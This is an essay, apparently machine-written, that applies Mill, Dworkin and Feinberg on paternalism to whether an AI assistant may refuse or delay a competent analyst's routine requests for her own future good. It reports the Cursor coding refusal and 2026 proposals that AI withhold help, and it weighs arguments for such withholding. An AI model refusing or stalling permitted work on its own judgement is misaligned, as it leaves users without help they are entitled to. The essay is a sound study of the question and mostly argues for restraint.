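# Protecting a Person's Future Autonomy as a Reason for an AI Assistant to Refuse a Present Request

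## The question: may an assistant refuse an answer for the user's own good?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can translate a letter, write a spreadsheet formula or produce a page of code from a request in ordinary language. A person who always receives finished work gets no practice in producing it, and may eventually lose the ability to. Some researchers therefore want assistants to sometimes withhold answers they could give, so that users stay able to manage alone. This is a form of paternalism, and philosophers have long argued about whether anyone may override a competent adult's wishes for that adult's own good. Here the good is itself a kind of freedom, since the user gets less of what she wants today and is supposed to be freer, or better able to run her own affairs, later.

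A hypothetical analyst, a mentally competent adult, answers questions about her company's sales. To do this she needs database queries, short programs that pull the relevant records from the company's files. She used to write them herself, but now, every working day, she describes what she wants and an AI assistant writes a query for her to run. After a year, she can't write a query unaided or check one written by someone else. Her requests harm nobody else, she isn't taking a course, and she has never asked the assistant to teach her. If she asks for another query tomorrow, may the assistant refuse for her own good?

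### Ways of withholding an answer

Withholding means not giving a direct answer that the assistant could give. It comes in several strengths, and refusal is the plainest. In March 2025 the assistant in Cursor, a code editor, stopped after writing some 750 to 800 lines of code for a user's racing game. The news site Inquirer reported in *Coding AI refuses to write code, tells user to learn programming* (2025) that its message included the advice “you should develop the logic yourself”. This was probably an accident. The user, janswist, had posted the message on Cursor's forum in *Cursor told me I should learn coding* (2025). A reply there on the company's behalf said the likely cause was a shortcut that had opened a mode in which Cursor instructs the underlying model not to write code. Unable to comply with the user's request, the model gave advice about learning instead. The episode is not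 evidence of a policy, but it shows roughly how a flat refusal for the user's own good would look to the user.

An assistant can also give only hints. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes a "Guided Hints" design that by default ignores direct requests for the final answer and nudges the user towards the next step. The user can unlock a hint or the solution only after attempting the step. Several companies sell something similar. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) names ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode, which all favour guiding questions over finished solutions.

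Delaying an answer is gentler than withholding it, since the user still gets the whole answer. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reviews the design idea of positive friction, small deliberate slowdowns that interrupt people's automatic responses. It cites findings that well-framed delays help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

Under a "try first" rule, the assistant gives its answer only after the user has attempted one. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), students wrote hints about the errors in a faulty solution and saw the AI's version only after finishing their own. Of their final hints, 12.5% identified none of the errors, compared with 25% for students who had the AI's help without having to try first and around 45% for the baseline group. These figures measure work done with the AI's help, not what the students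 could do later without it.

The differences are large for the analyst. If the assistant refuses, she has to find a colleague or another assistant. If it gives hints, she learns which two tables to combine and must work out the rest. If it delays, she gets the query at eleven instead of nine, and if it requires her to try first, she gets the query as soon as she has typed a draft, however poor. A reason good enough to make her spend ten minutes on a draft may fall well short of justifying a refusal.

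*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) offers designers much the same options (an initial attempt, delayed assistance, partial hints) and adds prompts to reflect. A prompt to reflect that comes with the answer is different, because it warns the user without withholding anything. For example, the assistant could tell the analyst that she has requested over two hundred queries this year and written none, and that she would probably struggle without the assistant, and then supply the query. Maier and colleagues tested a measure of this kind. Between exercises, learners read how much help they had requested and what that implied for their skills, while complete answers stayed available on request.

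Even a warning can become a burden. If the analyst has to read a notice every morning before her query appears, the warning is already a short delay. For *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (2026), Fan, Wong and colleagues ran a design workshop with 18 students who used ChatGPT alongside a second program that commented on how they were using it. They found tensions between assistance and reflection, and between the program's adjustments and the user's control. They argue that a system meant to preserve a learner's agency can constrain it by setting when and how she must reflect.

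### What makes withholding paternalistic

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), defined paternalism roughly as interfering with a person's liberty of action for reasons that refer only to that person's welfare, good, happiness, needs, interests or values.

The word “exclusively” means that restricting someone for another party's benefit is not paternalism. If the analyst's employer switches off finished queries because it wants staff who can catch a wrong figure before it reaches a client, it is protecting itself and its clients. If the company that runs the assistant shortens answers to save on computing, it is protecting its margins. Reasons are usually mixed, though, and Dworkin admitted that pure examples are hard to find. A Rhode Island court upheld his own first example, the law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets, partly because it thought injured riders might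 have to be supported at public expense.

His early definition was written for laws and coercion and fits an assistant awkwardly. His later entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Paternalism*, drops the reference to coercion. Under that definition, one party acts paternalistically when it interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, by act or omission, without the other's consent and only because it believes this will do the other good. For assistants, it is simplest to call it paternalism whenever one party acts against a person's wishes, or in place of her judgement, for her own good. Whether declining to write a query interferes with the analyst is open to dispute, since she remains free to write it herself, though she may no longer be able to.

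The warning is not paternalistic under any of these definitions. Dworkin held that laws forcing lenders to disclose the true rate of interest are not paternalistic, because they only supply information that a rational borrower would want. Some later writers use the word more loosely, including Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, whose "libertarian paternalism" would steer people by means that include reminders and warnings. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they say such steering forbids no option, so the analyst would still get her query.

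A case also falls outside the definition when the user consents. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for how well assistants support human agency, scores models on whether they encourage learning, using requests in which a simulated user asks for guidance without the answer. A model that withholds the answer is doing what that user wants. The analyst's case is hard because she has asked for the answer.

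### Three things called autonomy

Supporters and opponents of withholding an answer both appeal to autonomy, but they often mean different things by it. Three senses appear in Dworkin's essay, though he does not list them together. The first is present choice, meaning what a person decides now and her right to have others respect that decision. Dworkin writes that being able to choose is a good “independent of the wisdom of what is chosen”. The second is future freedom, the range of options she will have later. The third is her capacity for self-government, the abilities she needs to form, judge and carry out her own decisions over time.

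The analyst's present choice is to get the query. Her future freedom has probably narrowed in some ways, because she cannot now take a job that tests applicants on queries or keep working through a week when the assistant is down. Her capacity for self-government may also have suffered if she puts her name to figures she cannot judge. Withholding tomorrow's query would set aside her present choice for the sake of the other two.

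A person's future freedom can also increase while her capacity for self-government declines. A year of getting finished queries quickly may have earned the analyst a promotion and a choice of posts in which nobody writes queries. She then has more options but is less able to judge the numbers. Or she may have spent the hours she saved on an evening course in law, and an assistant that made her practise queries again would restore one ability but keep her from a career she prefers.

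Withholding an answer does not always serve the capacity for self-government either. A self-governing adult decides which skills to keep and which to hand over. If the analyst has thought it through and chosen to delegate her queries, an assistant that reopens the matter every morning takes over part of that decision. Fan and colleagues make a related distinction among students' control over the task, over their own thinking and over the interaction with the AI, and they observe that these can conflict. An appeal to "autonomy" therefore settles very little until its author has said which sense they mean and why it should prevail over the others.

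### Why the question is live

In 2026 several groups of researchers proposed that assistants should sometimes decline to help, or asked when they may. Liu, Christian and colleagues make the most direct proposal in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In their experiments, people did worse on their own after brief AI help. They conclude that since the best human collaborators “know when not to help, so too should AI”. Their example is a mentor whose student keeps bringing coding problems for the mentor to solve. It is close to the analyst's case but differs in two ways that favour their conclusion. The student presumably came to the mentor to learn, and the mentor responds to the pattern with a warning, in a talk about persistence and practice. Nothing in the example requires the mentor to refuse a competent adult who has heard the warning and still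 wants the code.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, asks when an AI system might “constrain, redirect or resist” a user's stated preferences for the sake of longer-term flourishing. It leaves the answer to future work but distinguishes guidance that a user has authorised from goals that somebody else has set for her. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) raises the same problem through the law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must act in another's best interests. It says an assistant with such a duty may sometimes depart from what the user says she wants, but it describes the assistant as an adviser with no moral authority over her.

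The companies' published rules lean towards answering. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to use the tool as they need, so far as that is safe and feasible. "Autonomy" there most naturally means present choice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is less one-sided. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", and notes that someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. But it treats the case differently if the person has said they want to improve, or if the assistant can reasonably infer that dependence is against their interest. The analyst has not expressed a wish to improve, so the case for refusing depends on that inference, and the document does not specify how much evidence it requires or whether it would ever justify more than voicing a concern.

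### Three answers, and what an argument for withholding must establish

On one view, the assistant may limit the analyst's present choice to protect her later freedom. This view goes back to John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, who opposed almost all paternalism but would not let a person sell himself into slavery. Its strongest form is hard paternalism, which holds that one may sometimes override even a fully voluntary choice by a competent adult.

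A more cautious answer is what the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called soft paternalism. On this view, the assistant may step in only if the analyst's choice is not voluntary enough, for instance because she doesn't know how much skill she has lost. If she knows and still wants the query, the assistant gives it to her.

The remaining answer is that the assistant may refuse only if the user asked it to in advance. This answer is modeled on Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin), who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas for release.

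Dworkin put the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere. He had legislators in mind, and an assistant has none of their powers, but the presumption seems a reasonable one to carry over, given that the analyst is an adult asking for something harmless. Anyone who would withhold her query for the sake of her future autonomy then has four facts to establish:

- The loss touches autonomy. Losing the skill must reduce her future freedom or her capacity for self-government, and not merely make her worse at one part of her job. Most people who can no longer do long division are no less free for it.
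- The loss is serious. The decisions against which Dworkin thought rational people would accept protection were “far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible”. He contrasted them with taking up chess, which may eat up a person's spare time and be hard to give up, but leaves the rest of her life intact.
- The loss is hard to reverse. If the analyst could relearn queries in a fortnight whenever she chose, she has kept the option all along and there is little to protect.
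- Milder means would not prevent it. Dworkin's principle of the least restrictive alternative rules out a limit on liberty if some other measure would achieve the same end, even an expensive or inconvenient one. A warning is an obvious candidate, and so is a practice mode that she can switch on herself.

The appeal to later freedom needs all four. A soft paternalist also needs evidence that the analyst's choice is not fully voluntary. If she did ask in advance to be refused, the case for refusing needs much less proof of harm, but the hard question is then whether her later request cancels that instruction.

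## Limiting a choice now to keep a person free later: Mill and Dworkin

The case for protecting the analyst's later freedom by refusing her request goes back to one paragraph, on selling oneself into slavery, in Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. If someone's conduct affects nobody else, other people may advise, instruct and persuade him, but the decision is his. Mill seems to break this rule in the slavery paragraph, which Dworkin made the starting point for a more general theory.

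### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

Mill came to slavery by way of promises. Adults should generally keep the agreements they make with one another, he wrote, but the law sometimes releases a person from an agreement because it would injure him. In England and most comparable countries a contract to become someone's slave had no legal force, and Mill thought this was right. His argument has five steps:

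1. We leave people's voluntary acts alone out of consideration for their liberty.
2. A voluntary choice is also evidence. What a person freely chooses is probably desirable to him, or at least endurable, and he will usually do best if he pursues his good in his own way.
3. A person who sells himself as a slave gives up all use of his liberty after that single act. He defeats the very purpose for which others let him dispose of himself.
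4. From then on, nobody can infer from his staying that he finds the life endurable, because he cannot leave.
5. The principle of freedom therefore cannot require that he “should be free not to be free”.

This argument combines a claim about evidence with a claim about the value of liberty. A servant who stays in a post he could leave presumably prefers it to his alternatives, but a slave's staying is not evidence of what he prefers, because he cannot leave. The claim about value is that respect for people's choices need not extend to a choice that would end their freedom to choose.

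Mill thought these reasons were "of far wider application", and anyone who wants to refuse the analyst will hope they apply to her. But he added that ordinary life continually requires people to accept some limit on their freedom, and he did not say how large a limit is too large. A job, a marriage and a mortgage all narrow a person's later options. He then focused mostly on whether people can get out of an agreement. He doubted that any agreement, except one about money or money's worth, should leave a person no liberty to retract it. He also reported, with reservations, Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements to provide personal services should never bind anyone beyond a limited time.

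The remedy Mill approved is fairly mild. A court that declines to enforce a slavery contract still lets a person serve a master for life, and only ensures that he can leave. For the analyst, the nearest equivalent would be a court that struck out a contract forbidding her to write her own queries. An assistant that refuses to write a query for her goes further, because it denies her what she wants now, while the court lets the would-be slave serve for as long as he wants.

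### Distant decisions and goods the untrained cannot judge

In his *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill discussed exceptions to the maxim that people are the best judges of their own interests. Dworkin points to two that look as if they could justify protecting the analyst's future.

One exception concerns a person who tries to decide irrevocably now what will be best for him in the distant future. Mill thought we should trust people's judgement when it rests on actual experience, especially present experience, and when they can change course if experience proves them wrong. Someone who binds himself decades ahead meets neither condition. The analyst mostly meets both, since she uses the assistant every working day, knows what it does for her, and may stop whenever she likes. But her experience has a gap, because she may not notice that she is losing the skill, even though she notices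 the speed every morning.

Mill's other exception covers goods that improve a person's mind or character, “the want of which is least felt where the need is greatest”. He thought uncultivated people cannot judge the value of cultivation. This is probably the best support in Mill for withholding an answer, because people who lack certain skills can't tell that they lack them. If the analyst can't check a query, she won't see that a figure is wrong, so the error won't prompt her to relearn. Still, she could write queries a year ago, so she had some idea of what the skill was worth when she began to hand it over. The exception better fits a new graduate who has never written a query.

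Mill would not have supported refusal even in the graduate's case. The philosopher C. L. Ten, in a chapter available on the Victorian Web as *Weak Paternalism*, notes that Mill did not recommend coercing normal adults for their own good. He wanted the government to provide services, such as education, that people would not obtain as effectively for themselves, and to leave adults free to use them or not. An assistant that followed this approach would offer the graduate lessons but still write the query.

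In the last pages of *On Liberty*, Mill turned from restraining people to helping them, and there he came closer to recommending that a helper hold back. Even when officials would do a job better, he thought, it is often desirable that people do it themselves, as “a means to their own mental education”. His examples were jury service, local government and voluntary associations. A supporter of withholding help can fairly cite this passage for the value of practice, but not for the claim that practice is worth protecting because it keeps a person free. Mill described these as “questions of development” with only a remote connection to liberty. He was also discussing which public tasks a government should take on, not how to answer an adult who asks for help with her own work.

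### Dworkin's insurance argument

Dworkin accepted Mill's conclusion about slavery but thought part of the reasoning was wrong. The question is whether to block the choice a person makes now to sell himself, and he makes that choice freely, even though his later conduct as a slave would show nothing about what suits him. He may even be right that the contract serves his interests, for instance if the price would feed his children. Dworkin thought the better reason for refusing such contracts was to preserve the person's liberty to make future choices. From this he drew a principle he called very narrow, which permits paternalism only to preserve a wider range of freedom for the person it restricts.

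Dworkin then used consent to decide how far the principle extends. Parents restrict their children partly in the hope that the children will later see why. Adults are in a different position, but they know they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or confused. Dworkin suggested that rational adults would therefore agree in advance to some protection against their own decisions, much as they take out insurance. Unlike Odysseus, who gave his crew an order, most people have never actually agreed to such protection. Dworkin was relying on hypothetical consent, meaning agreement that a person has not given but would give if she were rational and informed.

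The policy would cover decisions that are far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible, and Dworkin stressed that each condition matters. He was thinking particularly of decisions that leave a person unable to make reasoned choices afterwards, such as taking addictive drugs or destroying one's mental capacities. Taking up chess may be hard to reverse, but it is neither far-reaching nor potentially dangerous.

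Dworkin noted that someone might argue that even heroin would not seriously disturb an addict's normal life plans if a cheap and adequate supply were readily available. If so, the insurance argument might cover much less than it first seems to.

The same point applies to an AI assistant. The analyst's access to it is cheap and legal, and while it lasts she does her job and goes home on time. Part of the danger is that she could lose access, if the provider raised its price tenfold or her employer banned the tool. A second assistant would reduce that danger without requiring her to write any queries herself. It would do less about her inability to check an assistant's work, which remains however reliable her access is. If losing her skill is dangerous in Dworkin's sense, it is probably because she can no longer check the work she relies on.

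Thinking about insurance also helps explain why irreversibility matters so much. Suppose a try-first rule takes the analyst ten minutes on each of 230 working days, or about 38 hours a year, and suppose she could relearn queries from scratch in 75 hours. In terms of her time alone, the rule would be worthwhile only if she had a better than even chance of needing the skill again in any given year. If she could never relearn it, her possible loss would no longer be limited to 75 hours, and a much smaller chance of needing it might justify the same ten minutes a day. These figures are invented, but anyone arguing that rational users would accept such a rule needs real ones.

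It also needs a fair way of deciding what is rational. Dworkin admitted that a dispute about what rational people would accept may be a disguised dispute about values. His example was a driver who knows the risks and still finds seat belts too much trouble. Dworkin was inclined to think that such a driver, if otherwise like the rest of us, gives inconvenience an irrational weight. Ten doubts this. He suspects that we accept the mountaineer's risks because we admire mountaineering, and call the driver irrational because we don't admire going without a seat belt. The same could easily happen with the analyst. Someone who loves programming will think that any sensible person would spend ten minutes a day to keep the skill, while the analyst may care more about leaving work on time.

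Dworkin also considered what a restriction takes away. Requiring seat belts does not spoil driving, but banning mountain climbing would deprive some people of an activity central to their identity. For most analysts, having to write a short draft would be closer to the seat belt, while a flat refusal an hour before a deadline could take away much more.

### Two limits on the power to interfere

Dworkin argued that rational people would accept some paternalism, but he wanted to keep it to a minimum. He thought they would remember how much ignorance, ill will and stupidity there can be among lawmakers, and he gave the history of American drug legislation as an example.

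Dworkin's first safeguard was a heavy burden of proof. The authorities must raise the matter themselves and produce strong evidence of what the harm is and how likely it is. The citizen does not have to show that her conduct is safe, whereas the maker of a new drug must bring some evidence that it is not harmful. Dworkin adapted a maxim from criminal law: “better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty”. By this standard, the analyst doesn't have to prove she could cope without the assistant. Whoever wants to refuse her must show more than that people in her position score somewhat lower on a test of queries.

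Dworkin's other safeguard was the principle of the least restrictive alternative. It favours delays and compulsory drafts over refusals, but in *On Liberty* Mill gave a reason not to treat those measures as harmless. He wrote that a tax on alcohol whose only purpose is to make it harder to obtain is “a measure differing only in degree from their entire prohibition”. A deliberate delay is similar, except that it takes the user's time instead of money. If Mill was right, delays need the same kind of justification as refusals, though perhaps less of it.

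Mill did not have this objection to warnings. He thought the law could require a label on poison, because the buyer cannot wish to be unaware that it is poisonous. A notice telling the analyst that she could probably no longer write a query unaided would be acceptable for the same reason, at least the first time she saw it.

### Sneddon's deep and shallow autonomy

Shortly before he set out these two limits, Dworkin suggested that we would be most likely to consent to paternalism when it preserves a person's ability “to rationally consider and carry out his own decisions”. This ability is the capacity for self-government rather than future freedom, so the remark fits poorly with his talk of a wider range of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a related distinction between freedom, which concerns particular acts, and autonomy,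 which concerns the person as a whole.

In *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, Sneddon (2001) bases his revision of Dworkin on this difference. He argues that freedom matters only as a means to autonomy, and that "autonomy" has two senses. A person has shallow autonomy when she acts on a desire that she wants to have, as when she wants a coffee and is content to want one. Deep autonomy is self-rule, which requires her to consider whether her desires are worth having and what values she should live by, and to run her life accordingly. When the two conflict, Sneddon thinks deep autonomy is clearly more important.

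The two can come apart in either direction. Sneddon gives an example of each combination, and each has a counterpart in the analyst's office.

| Deep autonomy (self-rule) | Shallow autonomy (this choice) | Sneddon's example | The analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A patient directs her own treatment | She has thought about which skills to keep, and writes her own queries |
| Yes | No | A patient hands control of her treatment to a doctor | She has thought about it, and leaves queries to the assistant |
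| No | Yes | Someone is content to want coffee but has never asked whether it is worth wanting | She likes getting queries instantly and has never considered what she is losing |
| No | No | An advertisement prompts a purchase the buyer does not want to want | She means to practise, but gives in every morning when work piles up |

If the analyst has never considered the matter, withholding an answer might serve her deep autonomy by making her think. If she has, refusing would override a choice she made in governing her own life, since Sneddon states that a person can govern her own life while letting others control parts of it. She would type the same request in either case, so the assistant can't tell from the request alone which case it faces. It could ask her one question instead of refusing.

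Sneddon's explanation of what is wrong with slavery also differs from Mill's. Sneddon argues that all normal adults have the mental capacities for self-rule, and that those capacities give them a right to it. Treating one of them as property therefore treats equals unequally. A person who sells herself tries to give up the right while keeping the capacities that give it to her, so she does herself an injustice, and a state that allowed the sale would be allowing that injustice.

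This argument is hard to extend to the analyst. She is not giving up a right to run her own life, and her mental capacities are intact. Sneddon grants the same right to people who reason well and people who reason badly, so a decline in one skill would not affect it. To cover her case, he must also claim that others may limit a person's choices to protect the conditions in which she exercises self-rule. He does claim this for seat belts, helmets, stop signs and fluoride in drinking water, on the ground that they preserve health and keep options open. But unlike health, which almost any plan of life depends on, the ability to write a database query is necessary for very few.

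Sneddon's distinction between accidents and plans is more useful. He thinks a person who chooses to die after deep reflection may still be exercising self-rule. A road accident can't be, because nobody plans it. People can lose skills in either way. If the analyst lost her skill without noticing, the loss was an accident in this sense, and there is some reason to help her prevent more of it. If she decided to let the skill go, the loss was part of her plan.

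### The cigarettes and fried food objection

Taken literally, Dworkin's principle has an awkward consequence. Richard Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, defends Mill's ban on paternalism against both Dworkin and Feinberg. He points out that if the aim were to maximize each person's freedom over a lifetime, the law should ban cigarettes and fried food, since both shorten lives and death ends a person's freedom to choose. Feinberg took up the example and added that the law would also have to ban suicide, euthanasia, and any agreement that traded a significant part of a person's options for some other good.

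One could reply by giving more weight to the freedoms that matter most to the person. A man who loves fried food might then lose more freedom by giving it up than he would gain from a longer life. Feinberg thought this reply conceded the argument. Once we measure how strongly people want things, we are no longer protecting freedom but telling an adult that he may not do what he wants because he will be sorry later.

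Arneson's own solution is to separate freedom from autonomy. He defines freedom as the opportunity to act on one's desires, and autonomy as the right to make voluntary choices about one's own affairs and take responsibility for the results. Autonomy in this sense is close to respect for present choice. Paternalism may give a person more choices later, but it always reduces her autonomy because someone else has made the decision. On this view, a refusal might well give the analyst more career options next year, but it would still wrong her today.

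The objection seems decisive against any rule that simply maximises a person's future options. It is weaker against the insurance argument, which covers only severe and irreversible losses, and Dworkin accepted that people are entitled to take some risks with their lives, even very great ones. Fried food is still a problem for him, because one plate of chips is trivial but forty years of them may be far-reaching, dangerous and hard to undo. Whether his three conditions apply therefore depends on whether we consider the single meal or the whole diet, and the same problem arises with the analyst's queries.

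It is also unclear whether Mill meant the slavery passage to support a general principle. Szerletics describes several ways of handling it in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*. Some readers set the passage aside to keep Mill consistent. Others assume that anyone who would sell himself is not rational enough to take full responsibility for his future, which makes the refusal a case of soft paternalism. (Feinberg's main worry was that nobody could reliably tell whether such a contract was voluntary.) One can also read the passage as plain hard paternalism, and Szerletics warns that Mill may have had no single coherent position.

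Fuchs (2001), in *Autonomy, Slavery, and Mill's Critique of Paternalism*, thinks Mill did have one. Fuchs reads Mill as a consistent utilitarian, who judged rules by their effects on well-being, and argues that the slavery exception follows from the close connection Mill saw between well-being and autonomy. The word "autonomy" covers at least three ideas in Mill's work. If Fuchs is right, nobody can extend the exception to the analyst by analogy alone, without showing that people's lives go better when assistants refuse them.

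### One irrevocable act and many small ones

A person who sells himself into slavery gives up all later choice in one act, whereas the analyst's loss comes from some 230 requests a year, and before each one she was free to try writing the query herself. This difference is central to Ten's reading of Mill. Ten imagines a man who sells himself, comes to detest his condition after a few years and refuses to obey. If a court enforces the contract, it helps the owner harm someone who is now unwilling. A court that declines to enforce it therefore prevents one person from harming another, or does something close to it, and Mill's ordinary principle allows that.

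Ten then considers a "slavery" contract that comes up for renewal often and limits what the master may demand. He thinks the law should enforce this contract because the servant regularly gets the chance to stop. The analyst's arrangement comes up for renewal every morning and nobody will enforce it against her, so on Ten's reading the slavery exception is no reason to refuse her.

Ten also rejects D. H. Regan's more radical way of turning harm to oneself into harm to others. Regan proposed that a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet, has a serious accident and becomes more prudent is, in the relevant respect, a different person afterwards, so the reckless rider has injured somebody else. Similarly, today's analyst might be harming a later analyst who will regret the lost skill. Ten replies that a change in one attitude leaves most of a person as she was. Punishing the reckless rider would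 also burden the same man in his other projects, including promises he means to keep. Likewise, refusing the careless analyst's request would burden the same woman, who has promised her team a figure by noon. Regan's view also implies that an accident harms somebody else if the rider is injured but not if he is killed, since no later self survives to regret it.

A defender of refusal has a better argument against Ten's renewable contract. Renewal is good evidence of willingness only if leaving stays reasonably easy. Suppose a servant on three-month contracts does work that gradually damages his hands until no other employer would take him. He signs freely every time, but his fortieth signature is weaker evidence than his first that he likes the post. Similarly, the analyst might have been able to write a query in twenty minutes in January but need three days and a textbook by December. Her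 December request then shows less about what she prefers, because doing the work herself has become so much harder. This is a weaker version of Mill's point about the slave who stays, and its strength depends on how hard relearning would be for her.

Even so, it is unclear which decision we should judge. She loses a few minutes of practice by making tomorrow's query. That loss is neither far-reaching nor irreversible, and refusing the query would not bring the skill back. The loss over the whole year may be serious, but she never decided on it.

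The law sometimes sets one rule for a whole series of small choices. Dworkin's examples of paternalism include seat belt rules and compulsory saving for retirement. Seat belts are a poor parallel, since a single journey may end in a permanent injury and a single query cannot. Retirement saving is closer, because skipping one month's contribution does little harm, but someone who skips them all may discover the problem when she is too old to earn the money back. The analyst's case would be comparable only if there were a similar point after which she could no longer make up for lost practice.

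One way to test whether the total should count is to imagine that someone had offered her the whole year at once, with a working query every day and, by December, no ability to write or check one herself. If she would have accepted, she has little to complain about. If she would have declined, a series of requests that each seemed reasonable has led to a result she did not want. That concern is a reason to put the offer to her now. An assistant that refuses her instead is guessing at a decision she has never made. Once she answers, others can respect or dispute her decision about the whole, and she can still change it next week.

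Mill's exception would have more force if she could lose the skill permanently. If practice could no longer restore it after, say, eighteen months, the request that took her past that point would resemble the sale into slavery in that she could not undo it. But she would lose only one ability and keep the rest of her freedom. The argument would also support stepping in only shortly before that point, not refusing her ordinary requests in the first year.

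## Interfering only when the choice is not voluntary enough: Feinberg and his critics

Under both Mill's slavery exception and Dworkin's principle, a loss of later freedom counts against a choice. Taken literally, that test would also rule out ordinary unhealthy choices, such as eating fried food. Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, asked instead whether the choice is really the person's own. If it is, he argued, a competent adult may risk his health, money or prospects, and the law may not stop him for his own good. Others may step in if the choice is not really his own. On this view, what the analyst knows and wants when she asks for a query matters more than what the skill is worth.

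### Soft and hard paternalism

Hard paternalists would sometimes override even a fully voluntary choice. Soft paternalists would interfere with a dangerous choice only when it is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a temporary interruption is necessary to find out whether it is voluntary. Feinberg wrote about criminal law, but the distinction also applies to other restrictions.

Suppose a normally calm man who has been experimenting with hard drugs flies into a frenzy and seizes a butcher knife to cut his own throat. Feinberg thought others may stop him, because the wish comes from the drug and not from his own settled will. If he made the same decision while sober and well informed, and it harmed nobody else, Feinberg thought the law should leave him alone. Whether the decision is wise doesn't matter in either case.

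Feinberg would have preferred to call his view "soft anti-paternalism", since its aim is to carry out people's real choices, but he kept the usual label, "soft paternalism", to avoid confusion. To justify refusing the analyst, a hard paternalist must show that refusal would do her enough good to warrant overriding her, whereas a soft paternalist must show that her request doesn't express what she really wants, or that there is enough doubt about this to warrant asking her.

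### Personal sovereignty

The idea behind soft paternalism is that adults have an authority over their own lives much like a nation's authority over its territory. Other countries may think Peru's farm policy foolish, but they may not send officials to correct it. Feinberg called the individual's version personal sovereignty. It covers a person's body, privacy and property, and also the main decisions about how to live, such as what to study, whom to marry and “what skills and virtues to cultivate”. Whether to remain a person who can write database queries seems to be a decision of this kind. (Whether an assistant that merely declines to help interferes with her authority is a separate question.)

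Mill mostly defended the freedom to choose as a means to a good life. If that were the only reason to leave the analyst alone, it would no longer apply once someone showed that she had misjudged her interests. Feinberg treated the right to choose as basic, so it holds even when she chooses badly. He asked readers to imagine themselves as the person others want to restrain. Most would welcome a correction about the facts, but few would want someone else to overrule their judgement of which risks are worth taking. He added that even people who later regret a choice may not wish that someone had forced them out of it.

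Feinberg also held that sovereignty is all or nothing. One foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty just as a squadron of jets over its capital does, though the jets are more serious. On this view, if the decision is the analyst's, no benefit, however large, justifies making her spend even ten minutes on a draft.

He did consider a compromise that would protect only the decisions that shape a life, not trivial ones such as whether to fasten a seat belt. But people disagree about which decisions are trivial. Most motorcyclists may see a helmet as a minor nuisance, while for some, riding without one is part of a way of life they have chosen. Similarly, one analyst may think it trivial whether she writes queries, while another may have stopped writing them because she wants a career in managing people.

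### What makes a choice less than voluntary

Feinberg listed what a perfectly voluntary choice would require:

- The chooser is competent, and not, for example, an infant or severely deluded.
- Nobody is coercing her, and she isn't choosing under duress.
- Nobody is manipulating her by subtler means, such as hypnotic suggestion.
- She isn't choosing out of ignorance or a mistaken belief about the facts or the likely consequences.
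- Nothing is temporarily distorting her judgement, such as fatigue, rage, alcohol, pain or severe time pressure.

He thought this standard impossibly high, since hardly any everyday choice would meet all of it. If the analyst has a headache and asks for a query twenty minutes before a meeting, she already falls short on the last point. Voluntariness is therefore a matter of degree, and we have to decide how much is enough for the purpose at hand.

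Feinberg distinguished voluntariness from good sense. He thought it unreasonable to smoke or to leave a seat belt unfastened, but accepted that thousands of rational people do both voluntarily. Some people also prefer impulse and risk to prudence, and their reckless choices may express their character very well. A choice can be bizarre enough to raise a suspicion of mental disorder, but Feinberg wanted independent evidence of the disorder before anyone acted on that suspicion for long. Wanting a query quickly isn't bizarre, and a critic who thinks the analyst made a bad trade has not shown that her choice was involuntary.

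Factual mistakes are harder to deal with. Someone who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs, thinking it is salt, has not chosen to poison himself. But Arneson objected in 1980 that if every mistaken belief made a choice nonvoluntary, people would have no right to make mistakes at all. Feinberg agreed that people's errors about their own values are theirs to make. For errors of fact, he looked mainly at how certain the danger is. If we know that the "salt" is arsenic, we may stop even a diner who refuses to believe us. But a distinguished biochemist whose own experiments suggest that a drug is harmless may act on that view even if most of his colleagues disagree, as long as nobody knows for sure that he is wrong.

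The analyst might say that she could relearn how to write queries in a week, while researchers think it would take her two months. Feinberg gave laymen much less latitude to disagree with doctors about medical facts than he gave a biochemist with independent data, and the analyst is more like the layman. Still, unless the researchers have good evidence about people like her, her estimate looks more like a disputed opinion than like mistaking arsenic for salt.

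### The unsafe bridge and the sliding scale

Mill imagined an official who sees a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty is doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river. If the man hears the warning and still wants to cross, the official should let him. On Feinberg's reading, the official may presume, until he learns otherwise, that the man is making a mistake, because people rarely walk onto unsafe bridges on purpose and more often do so by mistake.

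The bridge example often helps people who want to intervene, but it justifies less intervention than they may think. The official may use force only because he has no time to give a warning, whereas an assistant can always put a warning above the query. The bridge must also be dangerous. Feinberg pointed out that nobody may stop a drunk man from walking home along a safe road, even if he barely knows what he is doing.

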